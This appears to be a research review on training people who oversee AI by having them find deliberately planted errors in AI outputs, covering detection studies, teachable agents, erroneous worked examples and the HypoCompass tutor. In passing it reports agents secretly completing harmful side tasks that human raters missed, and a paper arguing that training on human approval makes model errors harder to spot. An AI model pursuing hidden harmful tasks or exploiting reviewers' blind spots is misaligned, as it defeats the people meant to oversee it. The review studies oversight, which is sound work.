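# Using deliberately flawed AI personas to train the humans who oversee AI

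## What is the idea, and what problem is it meant to solve?

People check the code, answers and reports that AI systems produce, but they miss many of the mistakes. One proposed remedy is to let them practise on a flawed persona, an AI character set up to make chosen errors. The idea borrows from older kinds of training, such as simulators in which instructors stage equipment failures, and teachable agents, which are computer characters that a learner teaches or corrects.

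In a training session, the character might play a data analyst at an online shop and give the trainee six answers about last month's visitors, each with the code behind it. Four are sound. In another, the code correctly finds that visits from phones rose by 12%, but the character writes 21%. The last answers a question about customers aged 45 to 70, but its code counts customers of every age. The trainee can rerun the code, look at the data and question the character. She marks each answer as sound or flawed, and only then learns which two contained errors. If she catches the misreported figure but overlooks the missing age filter and marks a sound answer as flawed, the trainer shows her the line that should have been in the code and a way she could have noticed its absence (the count equals the shop's total number of customers). The next batch of answers includes another missing filter.

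The shop is invented, but researchers already plant both types of error. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a study of chatbots that analyse data, put errors into four of its ten statements. Two misstated a result that the code had computed correctly, and the other two were based on code that lacked a filter. The researchers chose these types because earlier work had found them common in AI-written analyses.

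### How it differs from other ways of teaching about AI errors

The hard part of overseeing an AI is picking out the flawed answer when all the answers look fine. A list of known errors gives trainees no practice at this, because they already know that every item on it is wrong. It also gives them no chance to mistake a sound answer for a flawed one.

Practice on an ordinary model has the opposite problem. The model will eventually make mistakes, but nobody knows in advance where, so nobody can tell the trainee what she missed. An error that a model makes without being asked to is a natural error. A planted error is one that somebody puts into an output on purpose. Planting errors gives the trainer an answer key, because the trainer knows where each error is and what kind it is. The trainer can also control how many errors there are and how hard they are to see. Experts could produce an answer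 key for natural errors too by reviewing a stock of real outputs, which is a serious alternative to the flawed persona. But this is slow, and the stock would include only errors that somebody had caught.

Something close to a flawed persona is already used in classrooms. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a course in which pupils configure their own chatbots. A separate model grades each configuration for clarity, coherence and specificity of constraints. If any grade is low, the system rewrites the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong, with no on-screen sign of the change. Pupils could stop the errors by writing better instructions, whereas a trainee working with a flawed persona has to find the errors, and the trainer afterwards reveals any she missed.

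A lecture on AI's limits would take less effort than training people with flawed personas. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written version of such a lecture on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and seventeen read only a general introduction. All of them then did eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answer in front of them. Four of the answers were wrong, and these were real errors that ChatGPT had made when the researchers gave it puzzles beforehand. Pupils who had read the full text adopted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%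 in the other group, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance. The text therefore did little to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. It seems mainly to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT was right. Pupils spent only about four minutes on the text, so the study is a weak test of what a proper course could do.

A longer course did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils in grades 8 and 9 that mixed explanation with practice. The pupils discussed faulty outputs together, then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good reply, judge the reply and revise the prompt. Two days later they did science problems they had not practised in the workshop. When they had accepted a prompt that left out important information,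 they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for pupils who had not attended. They also judged more accurately whether the model's replies were correct. Whole classes went into one group or the other, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups compared may have differed even before the workshop. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the practice and how much from the explanations. Still, the results give some reason to think that judging actual outputs teaches people something that a page of warnings doesn't.

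### Who would practise

An overseer is anyone whose job is to catch and correct an AI system's errors or misconduct. A reviewer judges individual outputs, such as a block of code, an answer or a report. A red-teamer tries to make a model fail before others do, for instance by looking for a phrasing that gets it to give dangerous instructions. A model auditor investigates what a model has learned to do in training or is disposed to do, which may include habits its developers never intended.

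The six-answer exercise suits a reviewer. A persona for training red-teamers would have to behave well until the trainee found the right provocation. A persona for training model auditors would have a flawed disposition that shows up across many conversations, perhaps without any single sentence being wrong.

AI agents carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reading outputs alone. On this view, somebody has to judge the actions while the agent is taking them. A flawed persona built to train people for that job would have to go wrong partway through a task, in one step out of many.

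### How much people miss

It takes two numbers to describe how well an overseer does. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a person wrongly flags. The trainee at the online shop flagged one of two flawed answers and one of four sound ones, so her hit rate was 50% and her false-alarm rate 25%. Either number alone can mislead, since someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate and is no use to anybody. (Researchers combine the two to separate sensitivity, how well a person tells flawed outputs from sound ones, from response bias, how readily a person flags anything at all.)

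People who are new to a subject are very bad at catching a chatbot's errors about it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied learners who used a chatbot to learn introductory statistics, which the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, consulted it as they liked while they worked through practice problems. They also had an online textbook, search engines, and a button under every reply for reporting a problem, with a small bonus for reporting. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the university where Li teaches, puts the average chance of successfully reporting an error at about 15%. Participants who met the errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60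 to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some participants may have noticed a mistake without pressing the button to report it, but the scores suggest that most noticed nothing. Li and colleagues call their setting quasi-experimental, which usually means that the researchers did not assign everyone at random. Part of the gap may therefore have other causes, though thirty points is a lot to explain that way. Some participants checked a reply only when it clashed with what they already believed, which is a poor habit for beginners, though a reasonable one for experts.

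Experts did better, but by less than one would hope. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited twelve people with teaching experience to rate twelve teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored every video alone. Then they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They excluded replacements that an expert could not have checked from the video or on which the experts had no clear consensus, which left 26 planted errors. They warned the experts that the AI judge could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not mention that any errors were deliberate.

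If a mark of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the 80 sound scores. They caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These figures may overstate how well reviewers would usually do, because the experts had already scored the same videos and could compare the planted scores with their own. They may also understate it, because the experts agreed only moderately with one another in the first round, so a two-point error on something like pacing may have looked to some of them like a difference of taste.

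At rates like these, a reviewer's flags become less reliable when errors are rare. If five of 100 outputs are flawed, a reviewer with a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags about two of the flawed outputs, misses three, and also flags nine or ten sound ones. About four in five flags are then mistaken. This assumes that both rates stay the same as errors get rarer, but the hit rate may well fall.

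In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions from existing test sets, ranging from reading comprehension to graduate-level science, and selected those on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. Forty-six paid raters saw the model's two most likely answers to such questions, with a short explanation of each, and then gave their own answers. On questions the model had got wrong, raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

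That figure overstates how often raters adopted a wrong answer. In those cases, 22% of the suggestions they adopted were correct, presumably because the model's second candidate was sometimes right, so raters adopted a wrong answer a little under half the time. The suggestions also didn't clearly hurt accuracy. Raters got 25% of these questions right with suggestions and 19% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and most people could not have answered these questions anyway. The more worrying comparison is with the questions the model had got right, where its suggestions raised raters' accuracy from 44% to 61%. Raters therefore benefited from the model's correct answers but did little to correct its wrong ones, which is where a human check is supposed to help.

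The same study included a task closer to a model auditor's work. Raters read records of AI agents doing jobs such as organising emails or booking travel, and said whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. In about two thirds of the records, the agent had also completed a harmful side task, following instructions that the researchers removed before the raters saw the record. The raters' majority verdict was right for 42% of the records in the test set, whereas calling every record suspicious would have been right for around two thirds.

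None of these studies included people who oversee frontier models for a living. Such people may miss fewer problems than statistics beginners or online raters, but they also review longer outputs from models stronger than GPT-5-mini, which may make them miss more.

### Why people miss errors

Practice at spotting errors doesn't teach people the subject itself, so a flawed persona is the wrong remedy if people miss errors mainly because they lack knowledge. Some of the results above seem to fit that description. In the EduPanel study, all twelve experts accepted a biology video that put DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, and one said they didn't know enough to judge.

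The best evidence that checking is part of the problem comes from a study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python wrote small functions with the help of a coding agent, in two rounds of three tasks. In one task per round, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input but still passed the checks that came with the task. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

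In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check. But in 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero. In five other cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognize what it meant.

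Thinking up a test that the code might fail is a skill, and it seems people could learn it by trying, missing defects and being shown what they missed. Programming experience mattered too. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these are small groups. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using the tools a lot does not appear to teach people to check them.

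Another approach, which can be combined with training overseers, is to change what they see. Results so far are mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for an agent that operates a computer. The display spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on their learning were mixed.

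### Two claims that must both hold

Flawed personas are worth using only if practice on planted errors makes people better at finding errors. The skill must also transfer to natural errors, which nobody planted and which were not in the training.

The programming study weakly supports the claim that practice builds skill. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their three solutions had fared. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in that round and 51% in the next. They checked about nine times in ten in both rounds, but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. This is roughly what supporters of flawed personas would predict. However, no comparison group went without the feedback, so familiarity with the tasks could account for some of the rise. One participant said that the results had made them suspect a trap, and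 that suspicion may not last long outside an experiment. The same data suggest that alertness fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, although only six people were in that second group. HypoCompass, a tutor in which novice programmers debug the code of simulated students, offers a more direct test of whether practice builds skill.

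The claim that skill at finding planted errors transfers to real ones is more doubtful. People plant errors based on their idea of what errors look like, and a model's own mistakes may not match it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing AI safety research over to AI agents, warns of "alien mistakes" that do not resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to spot. It also gives a reason to expect this gap to widen. Developers train models on human approval, which pushes outputs towards looking correct to human judges, so the remaining errors would tend to be ones people overlook. The paper bases this argument on how training works and does not measure the effect in reviewers. If it is right, trainees could get steadily better at finding planted errors without getting much better at catching real ones.

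A score on planted errors therefore cannot show on its own that the training works. People who build automated checkers have faced the same problem. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise model-written code and, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), tested them on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. A trial of human overseers would also need both kinds of error.

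## Do learners get better at finding errors by correcting a character that makes them?

Most research on characters that make mistakes comes from schools, where the aim is to teach children science or maths. Children who teach or correct such a character often learn the subject better, and in one small experiment they also corrected their own work more often. But researchers have rarely tested whether these children get better at finding someone else's errors, which is what an overseer has to do.

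There are three main explanations for the gains. Children may work harder for a character than they would for themselves. They may find it easier to check work when they don't also have to produce it. Or wrong reasoning may itself be instructive, particularly beside a correct version. It matters which explanation is right, because some of these benefits would do little for an adult who reviews AI output for a living.

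### Working harder for somebody else

Betty's Brain is a teachable agent that researchers at Vanderbilt University created for science lessons. A pupil teaches the character, Betty, by drawing a map of causes and effects, in which each arrow shows that one thing raises or lowers another. Suppose a pupil is learning how a fever works. When germs invade, the brain raises the body's target temperature. This reduces blood flow to the skin, so less heat escapes and the body warms up. The pupil draws the arrow from target temperature to blood flow correctly, but mistakenly draws the next one to show that less blood flow increases heat loss. The pupil then asks Betty what happens to heat loss when the target temperature rises. Betty follows the arrows, highlighting each in turn, and concludes that heat loss rises. That would cool the body, so the pupil can tell that one of the arrows is wrong.

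Nobody planted this error, so Betty is not a flawed persona. Her answers come entirely from the map, and a wrong answer exposes a mistake or a gap in what the pupil has drawn. (Some newer teachable agents, which use language models to play novice programmers, are closer to a flawed persona.)

To test whether the teaching itself matters, researchers gave the same Betty's Brain software to two groups of 8th-graders learning biology. One group believed they were teaching the agent, and the other believed they were learning for themselves. The first group spent more time on activities such as reading, and learned more. Lower-achieving pupils benefited most. The researchers called this the protégé effect, meaning that students make more effort to learn for their agents than for themselves.

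The researchers then repeated the comparison with 5th-graders who thought aloud. Children who were teaching an agent talked about it as though it had a mind and shared responsibility for the answers. These children also acknowledged errors more readily, showing displeasure at wrong answers and talking about what had caused them. The researchers suggest that an agent gives children somebody to feel responsible for, and that it protects their egos because the failure is partly the agent's.

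Some of the benefit lasts after children stop using the agent. *Preparing Students for Future Learning with Teachable Agents* (Chin, Dohmen and colleagues, 2010) reports two classroom studies with elementary schoolchildren. Those who had used teachable agents were better prepared to learn new science from their ordinary lessons without the software. This is a kind of transfer, but from learning one science topic to learning another.

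But effort doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Teaching social robots* (2025), 114 children aged 8 to 11 taught a humanoid robot to tell where imaginary aliens came from, using features such as colour. For some children, the robot always answered correctly. For others, it made the mistakes expected of a learner, getting new material wrong and then answering correctly once the child had covered it. For the rest, it was right about new material but wrong about what it should just have learned.

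Both kinds of mistake led children to teach more. At each opportunity, they offered about 1.7 or 1.8 pieces of teaching, such as a correction or an explanation, compared with 1.3 when the robot was always right. But only the children whose robot made the odd mistakes learned more. On a test afterwards, they placed 5.9 of 8 aliens correctly, against 4.7 for children whose robot made ordinary mistakes and 4.4 for those whose robot made none. The amount of teaching did not account for this advantage. The researchers suspect that the odd mistakes surprised children into paying closer attention.

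Effort on a character's behalf is probably the least useful of the three benefits for overseers. A child may well feel responsible for Betty's education, but a professional reviewer is unlikely to feel responsible for a persona whose errors her employer planted. She also can't blame the persona for a bad result, because the score at the end of a training session is her own.

### Checking without having to solve

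A child doing a sum has to solve it and watch for mistakes at the same time. Checking someone else's sum removes part of that load. Okita (2014), in *Learning from the folly of others*, cites experiments by Gelman and Meck in which pre-school children watched a puppet count. Nearly all noticed when the puppet made a mistake, and they could check counts that were beyond their own counting ability.

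Okita tested whether children who practise checking somebody else's work start to check their own. Her two experiments involved 62 children aged 9 to 11, from two schools in a poor part of New York where maths results were well below the state average. A dinosaur character called ProJo wrote out its calculations on the screen and asked the children to catch its mistakes. A child who saw a mistake pressed a stop button and dragged a hand icon to it.

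The first experiment lasted an hour, including 45 minutes of training. Forty children practised a multiplication shortcut. To multiply 25 by 240, for example, they could split 240 into 4 × 60, multiply 25 by 4 to get 100, and multiply that by 60. Half the children solved ten problems alone, while the other half solved five and watched ProJo attempt five. ProJo solved two correctly and made a common careless slip in another. In the remaining two, it made the kinds of mistake that the child watching had made in a test the day before, though the children did not know this.

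The children never flagged a correct solution. They caught 85% of the common slips but only 43% of the mistakes that resembled their own. There were twice as many of the second kind, so they caught about 57% of errors overall. Okita offers two explanations for the gap. The common slips were mostly arithmetic errors, which children could check against facts they remembered, while the mistakes like their own were errors in a procedure that was new to them. A mistake may also stand out more if you would never make it yourself. Either way, being free to concentrate on checking did not help much when the children shared the character's misunderstanding.

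Okita concludes that children caught ProJo's mistakes more easily than their own. Part of the evidence is that the ProJo group scored 74% on ProJo's five problems, while the other group solved 58% of theirs. This comparison favors the ProJo group because leaving a correct solution alone counted as a success, so a child who never pressed the button would have scored 40%.

In the first experiment, the ProJo group's maths test scores rose by 15 points and the other group's by 2, but the difference could be due to chance. Children who worked alone sped up straight after the first problem and then made more mistakes, while those with ProJo slowed down after first watching it, then gradually became faster and more accurate. Okita took this pattern as a sign that longer training might have a larger effect.

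She therefore gave 22 other children an hour of training on each of two days. They worked on 14 puzzles, each with six to eight short multiplication problems and a rule about which numbers were allowed. The ProJo group solved ten of the puzzles and watched ProJo do the other four. ProJo made one mistake in each, such as writing 4 × 8 for 32 when the rule allowed only numbers from 1 to 4. The next day, all the children took a test on paper without ProJo, and this time the difference between the groups was large.

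| | Worked alone | Took turns with ProJo |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (40 children)** | | |
| Test score, before and after | 51%, 53% | 50%, 65% |
| Average calculation time, before and after | 124 s, 111 s | 113 s, 120 s |
| **Second experiment (22 children)** | | |
| Final test: correct calculations | 55% | 96% |
| Final test: correct and within the rules | 43% | 88% |
| Changes to own answers during training | 9.6 | 32.6 |
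| Changes that were correct | 8.6 | 18.8 |

A 41-point gap after two hours of training is surprisingly big, and because the experiment included so few children, I expect a repeat would find a smaller one.

The group that worked alone got 55% of calculations correct on the final test, down from 68% on the second day of training, so part of the gap may come from that group performing below its usual level on the day of the test.

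Children in the ProJo group changed their own answers more than three times as often as children who worked alone, and made more correct changes in total. But only 58% of their changes were correct, compared with 90% in the other group. The practice may have made them readier to doubt their answers without making them much better at telling which ones were wrong. That matters little in a maths lesson, where a child can change an answer again, but a reviewer who doubts sound work wastes other people's time. The ProJo group's changes did become more accurate from the first day to the second.

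Overseers already check work that somebody else produced, so training mostly can't help them by freeing them from solving the problem themselves. The ProJo results are more useful as a warning about which errors a reviewer will miss. A trainer could test trainees beforehand, as Okita did, and plant the errors each one is prone to make.

### Seeing what wrong reasoning looks like

An erroneous worked example is a step-by-step solution with at least one mistake for the learner to find and fix. The learner has no character to teach or look after, so these examples test more directly whether the mistakes themselves help people learn.

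Adams, McLaren and colleagues report the most encouraging result in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*. They gave decimal problems to 208 middle-school pupils. One group identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, while the other solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The groups did about equally well on an immediate test. A week later, the pupils who had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, so the average pupil in that group did better than roughly 73% of the other group. They were also better at judging whether their own test answers were right, though they liked the lessons less.

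McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the study with 390 pupils. They again found no difference at first and an advantage later, but the advantage was about half as large, at 0.33 standard deviations. If such training were tried on overseers, a test at the end of the session could therefore miss the benefit.

However, these two studies don't show that the errors caused the gain. The comparison groups solved problems instead of studying worked solutions, which help pupils anyway. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations across 55 studies. A fairer test would compare worked solutions that contain errors with worked solutions that don't.

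Studies comparing the use of incorrect examples with the use of correct ones alone have had mixed results. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin, 2009), 74 pupils compared either two correct examples or a correct example with an incorrect one. Those who saw incorrect examples learned the procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. They also talked more about the correct concepts while explaining the examples, as would be expected if the contrast drew their attention to why the right answer was right.

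A larger study did not find this effect. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, Durkin (2012) assigned 342 pupils to compare correct and incorrect examples side by side, to study them one after the other, or to study only correct ones. Overall, the three groups learned about equally well. After roughly two hours of lessons, about 36% of pupils were still highly confident when they made errors. In *Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?*, Isotani, Adams and colleagues (2011) also found no advantage for erroneous examples over correct ones, or over problem solving, among 255 pupils.

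Results for adults are no better. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, by Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, reports that adding erroneous examples to an online fractions tutor for undergraduates made no significant difference to learning.

*Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023), an algebra study, found that worked examples of every kind reduced pupils' misconceptions. Incorrect examples had a further benefit for problem solving, which the researchers attributed to pupils giving more principled explanations of the procedures. On this account, erroneous examples help because learners work out why a step is wrong, and simply seeing a mistake does little. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025), which covers 42 papers,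 also stresses the design of the activities in which learners explain errors.

In *Can Feedback, Correct, and Incorrect Worked Examples Improve Numerical Magnitude Estimation Precision?*, Fitzsimmons, Morehead and colleagues (2021) taught people to place numbers more precisely on a line. Correct examples helped but incorrect ones did not, and the researchers concluded that training had to include corrective feedback. This supports the part of the flawed-persona plan that shows trainees what they missed. It also suggests asking trainees to explain the error before moving on.

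It is unclear which learners benefit most. According to the Learning Scientists' blog post *Learning Math from Errors*, the delayed gain in Adams and colleagues' study held for pupils of varying ability. In Große and Renkl's work with probability problems, the benefit depended on how much learners already knew. Barbieri and Booth found that incorrect examples particularly helped pupils who knew little. In Durkin's larger study, pupils with few misconceptions learned procedures better when they saw correct and incorrect examples one after the other than when they compared them directly. Okita's first experiment suggests giving errors to learners who are struggling. Children who had got a problem wrong did better on the final test if they next watched ProJo make a mistake (54% against 33%), whereas children who had got it right did better if they solved another problem themselves (72% against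 58%). She treats these figures as tentative because the groups were small.

The pattern, if there is one, is that errors help people who have something to learn from them. This is a difficulty for training expert overseers, who may know the subject thoroughly and still fail to check for errors.

### Did anyone get better at finding errors?

Nearly all the gains above are in subject knowledge, and most of the rest are in judging or correcting one's own work. This is true even in fields where the main skill is finding what is wrong. In *Self-Regulated Learning with Case-Based Worked Examples*, Kopp, Stark and colleagues gave medical students worked cases with or without errors, then tested their diagnostic knowledge but not their ability to catch another doctor's mistake.

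A few studies counted the errors that learners found. *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* (Beege, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the job of reviewing an AI's work. In that study, 128 students received examples of code with errors in syntax (the structure of the code), errors in logic, both or neither. Novices rarely found the errors in logic and did not learn from them. Errors in logic matter most in AI-written code, because a computer will usually reject code with broken syntax but will run code that does the wrong thing.

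Ceranic, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a flawed persona. They had 31 children aged 6 to 8 listen to a robot read a book aloud and correct its mistakes. The number of mistakes the children identified differed between versions of the robot, but there was too little data to tell whether the type of mistake affected their learning.

Neither these studies nor Okita's show that practice improved detection. To test this, researchers would need to give trained and untrained learners new work by another character, containing a mix of sound and flawed answers, and compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates.

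The training may still help indirectly. People who know a subject better tend to catch more errors in it, as the advanced programmers did in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, so reviewers who learn the subject from a persona's mistakes should get better at reviewing. But if that is the only benefit, an ordinary course might provide it more cheaply.

The classroom studies also made errors easier to find than they are in an overseer's work. Okita introduced ProJo as a pupil from the school year below, asked children to look out for careless mistakes, and put a mistake in most of what they checked. An overseer may check a model that knows more than she does and is usually right. The pre-schoolers who checked counts beyond their own ability give some hope that people can supervise work they couldn't do themselves, but these children had only a few simple rules to apply.

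## What happened when novice programmers practised on simulated students?

HypoCompass, the tutor in which beginners debug simulated students' code, is closer to a reviewer's work than the school software is, because a language model wrote the code and the researchers tested debugging afterwards. The 19 students who tried it scored about 12% higher on a test after using it than on one before, but there was no comparison group that took both tests without the tutor. In a later trial with comparison groups, learners who practised on planted bugs got reliably better at locating bugs only when they also had guidance written for the specific program they were debugging, which suggests that practice alone is not enough.

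### What the learner does

*How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tutor that casts the learner as a teaching assistant. She reads a short programming problem and writes tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. She sorts the tests into categories, such as lists that contain negative numbers, and each category represents a guess about what might go wrong. The tutor hints at categories she has missed and corrects her if she gets an expected output wrong.

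Three simulated students then queue up for help, each with a buggy program. The learner picks or writes a test that exposes the problem and chooses an explanation from a short list. If she is right, the simulated student makes the smallest change that fixes that bug and shows it in colour. If she is wrong, it says it is confused and describes program behaviour that doesn't fit her explanation. Once she confirms that all the bugs are gone, she moves on to the next student. A standard session has two problems, with three simulated students for each.

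Learners never write or repair any code. Ma and colleagues wanted them to spend their time forming hypotheses about bugs, which earlier research had found to be a bottleneck in debugging, so they left everything else to the language model. They also expected that working on other people's errors would motivate learners and protect their confidence, much as in the protégé effect.

The tutor therefore trains people to write tests that reveal bugs and to explain the bugs those tests reveal. Reviewers need both skills, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study found it harder to think of revealing tests than to understand the results.

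### How the tutor gets its bugs

An instructor supplies a problem, a correct solution and about ten test inputs. The tutor prompts GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to act as a novice who makes mistakes and to write different buggy solutions. It is hard to get bugs that behave differently through prompting alone, so the tutor generates far more programs than it needs and selects among them. In an evaluation on six problems, it generated an average of 24 programs per problem.

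To do this, it runs every program on the instructor's tests and records a 1 for each test passed and a 0 for each test failed. It discards programs that pass every test, then keeps those whose records are far apart. The distance between two records is Euclidean, which here is the square root of the number of tests on which the two programs' results differ.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. Program A initially sets the largest number to 0, so it fails when every number is negative. Program B ignores minus signs when it compares numbers. Program C stops before it reaches the last number.

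| List | Correct answer | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3 | −1 | 0 (wrong) | −3 (wrong) | −1 |
| 1, 2, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 (wrong) |
| 4, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 (wrong) |
| 8, 2, 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, −9 | 4 | 4 | −9 (wrong) | 4 |
| **Record** | | (0,1,1,1,1) | (0,1,1,1,0) | (1,0,0,1,1) |

A and B differ on one test, so the distance between them is 1. A and C differ on three tests (a distance of about 1.73), and B and C differ on four (a distance of 2). If the tutor needs two exercises, it keeps B and C.

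Program A is still useful, because it behaves most like B. Its explanation goes on the list of choices for B as a distractor, meaning a wrong answer that looks right. A learner who has only seen B fail on the list of negative numbers could easily conclude that the program starts from 0. The last test rules this out, since a program that started from 0 would get 4 and −9 right. If she chooses the distractor anyway, the tutor can use that test to show her why it is wrong. (HypoCompass actually gives each exercise two distractors.)

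The method compares bugs only by the tests they fail. If a buggy program passes all the instructor's tests, the tutor treats it as correct and discards it. Such bugs are like the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers so often missed, so a trainer who used this method for reviewers would need very thorough tests. For a research report or a legal summary, there may be no tests to run, and the trainer would need another way to tell whether two errors were alike.

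Another difficulty was that the model, when asked to correct a particular error, almost always corrected every other error too. The researchers reworded the request as a translation from an old snippet of code to a new one, which cut this over-fixing by 70%. People still had to check the results. About 92% of the explanations and 86% of the fixes met the researchers' standards before editing.

A complete set of materials for one problem, including nine buggy programs, took 15 minutes to check and edit. An experienced teaching assistant needed about an hour to write a similar set, and one said that after 30 minutes "the importance of the bug I create would start to decline". Preparing programs with deliberate errors therefore takes little time, at least when the programs are short.

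### What the students gained

The 19 students came from four American institutions and had an average age of 20.7. Ma and colleagues excluded people who had a lot of programming experience or who solved a screening exercise quickly. In about an hour, each student took a test, practised with HypoCompass and took a second test, with up to 20 minutes for each test.

| | Change in score | Change in time taken |
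|---|---|---|
| **Whole test (7 questions)** | +11.7% (p = 0.033) | −13.6% (p = 0.003) |
| **Choosing tests (3 questions)** | +6.1% | −23.6% |
| **Explaining bugs (4 questions)** | +15.8% | −9.0% |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the true effect were zero. The score changes are probably in percentage points, because the changes on the two parts average to the total change when weighted by their number of questions. If so, the typical student's score rose from about 45% to about 57%.

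Students improved most at explaining bugs, but they also had more room to improve there, since they started at 38% on those questions and 54% on the others. This is less encouraging for overseers than the reverse would have been, because reviewers are not given a failed test. They have to think of a test that the output might fail, and students improved only slightly at that. Ma and colleagues do not report whether this small gain could be due to chance.

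The trial's biggest weakness is that it had no control group. Students may have done better the second time because they knew what kind of questions to expect. The researchers varied which problem came first, so a difference in difficulty between the two tests probably doesn't explain the gain. Students also took the second test right after practising, so we don't know how long the gain lasted.

Students had also seen both practice problems before, one in the first test and the other in the screening exercise. Ma and colleagues reused them so that students could concentrate on debugging instead of working out what the program was for. The second test used a different problem from the first, so students couldn't repeat their earlier answers. Still, a reviewer often has to understand unfamiliar work before checking it, and HypoCompass spared students most of that step.

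People wrote the bugs in the tests, and none of those bugs appeared in the practice, so if the practice caused the gain, the students must have learned more than a list of particular mistakes. Ma and colleagues conclude that the skills could transfer to real-world bugs, but this overstates the result, because the test bugs were still planted. The students practised on a weak model's imitation of beginners and were tested on bugs that people had made up. Overseers would need to go from planted errors to the natural errors of a strong model, which the trial did not test.

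A more basic limitation is that every program in the practice contained a bug, and the novices knew it. They learned to work out what was wrong with a program, which is different from deciding whether anything is wrong. Because the practice included no correct programs, the study could not measure the false-alarm rate, or how often novices saw bugs in correct code.

The students' confidence in their debugging also rose by 15%, which is a good sign if their skill rose to match. However, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident in most of the defective code they handed in.

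Ma and colleagues planned controlled comparisons in classrooms, but when they summarised the work in 2025, they reported on only the original 19 students.

### Simulated students that taught other skills

Other researchers have given learners a simulated student and found benefits, but mostly in writing code or in teaching.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-by-Teaching with ChatGPT*, had 20 university students teach GPT-4 to solve the eight queens puzzle, which involves placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Another 21 students watched the same instructional videos but wrote the program themselves. On a knowledge test, the students who taught GPT-4 had an adjusted average of 11.9 out of 15, compared with 10.5 for the others. They also wrote clearer pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language, but both groups' pseudocode scored 3.8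 out of 5 for correctness.

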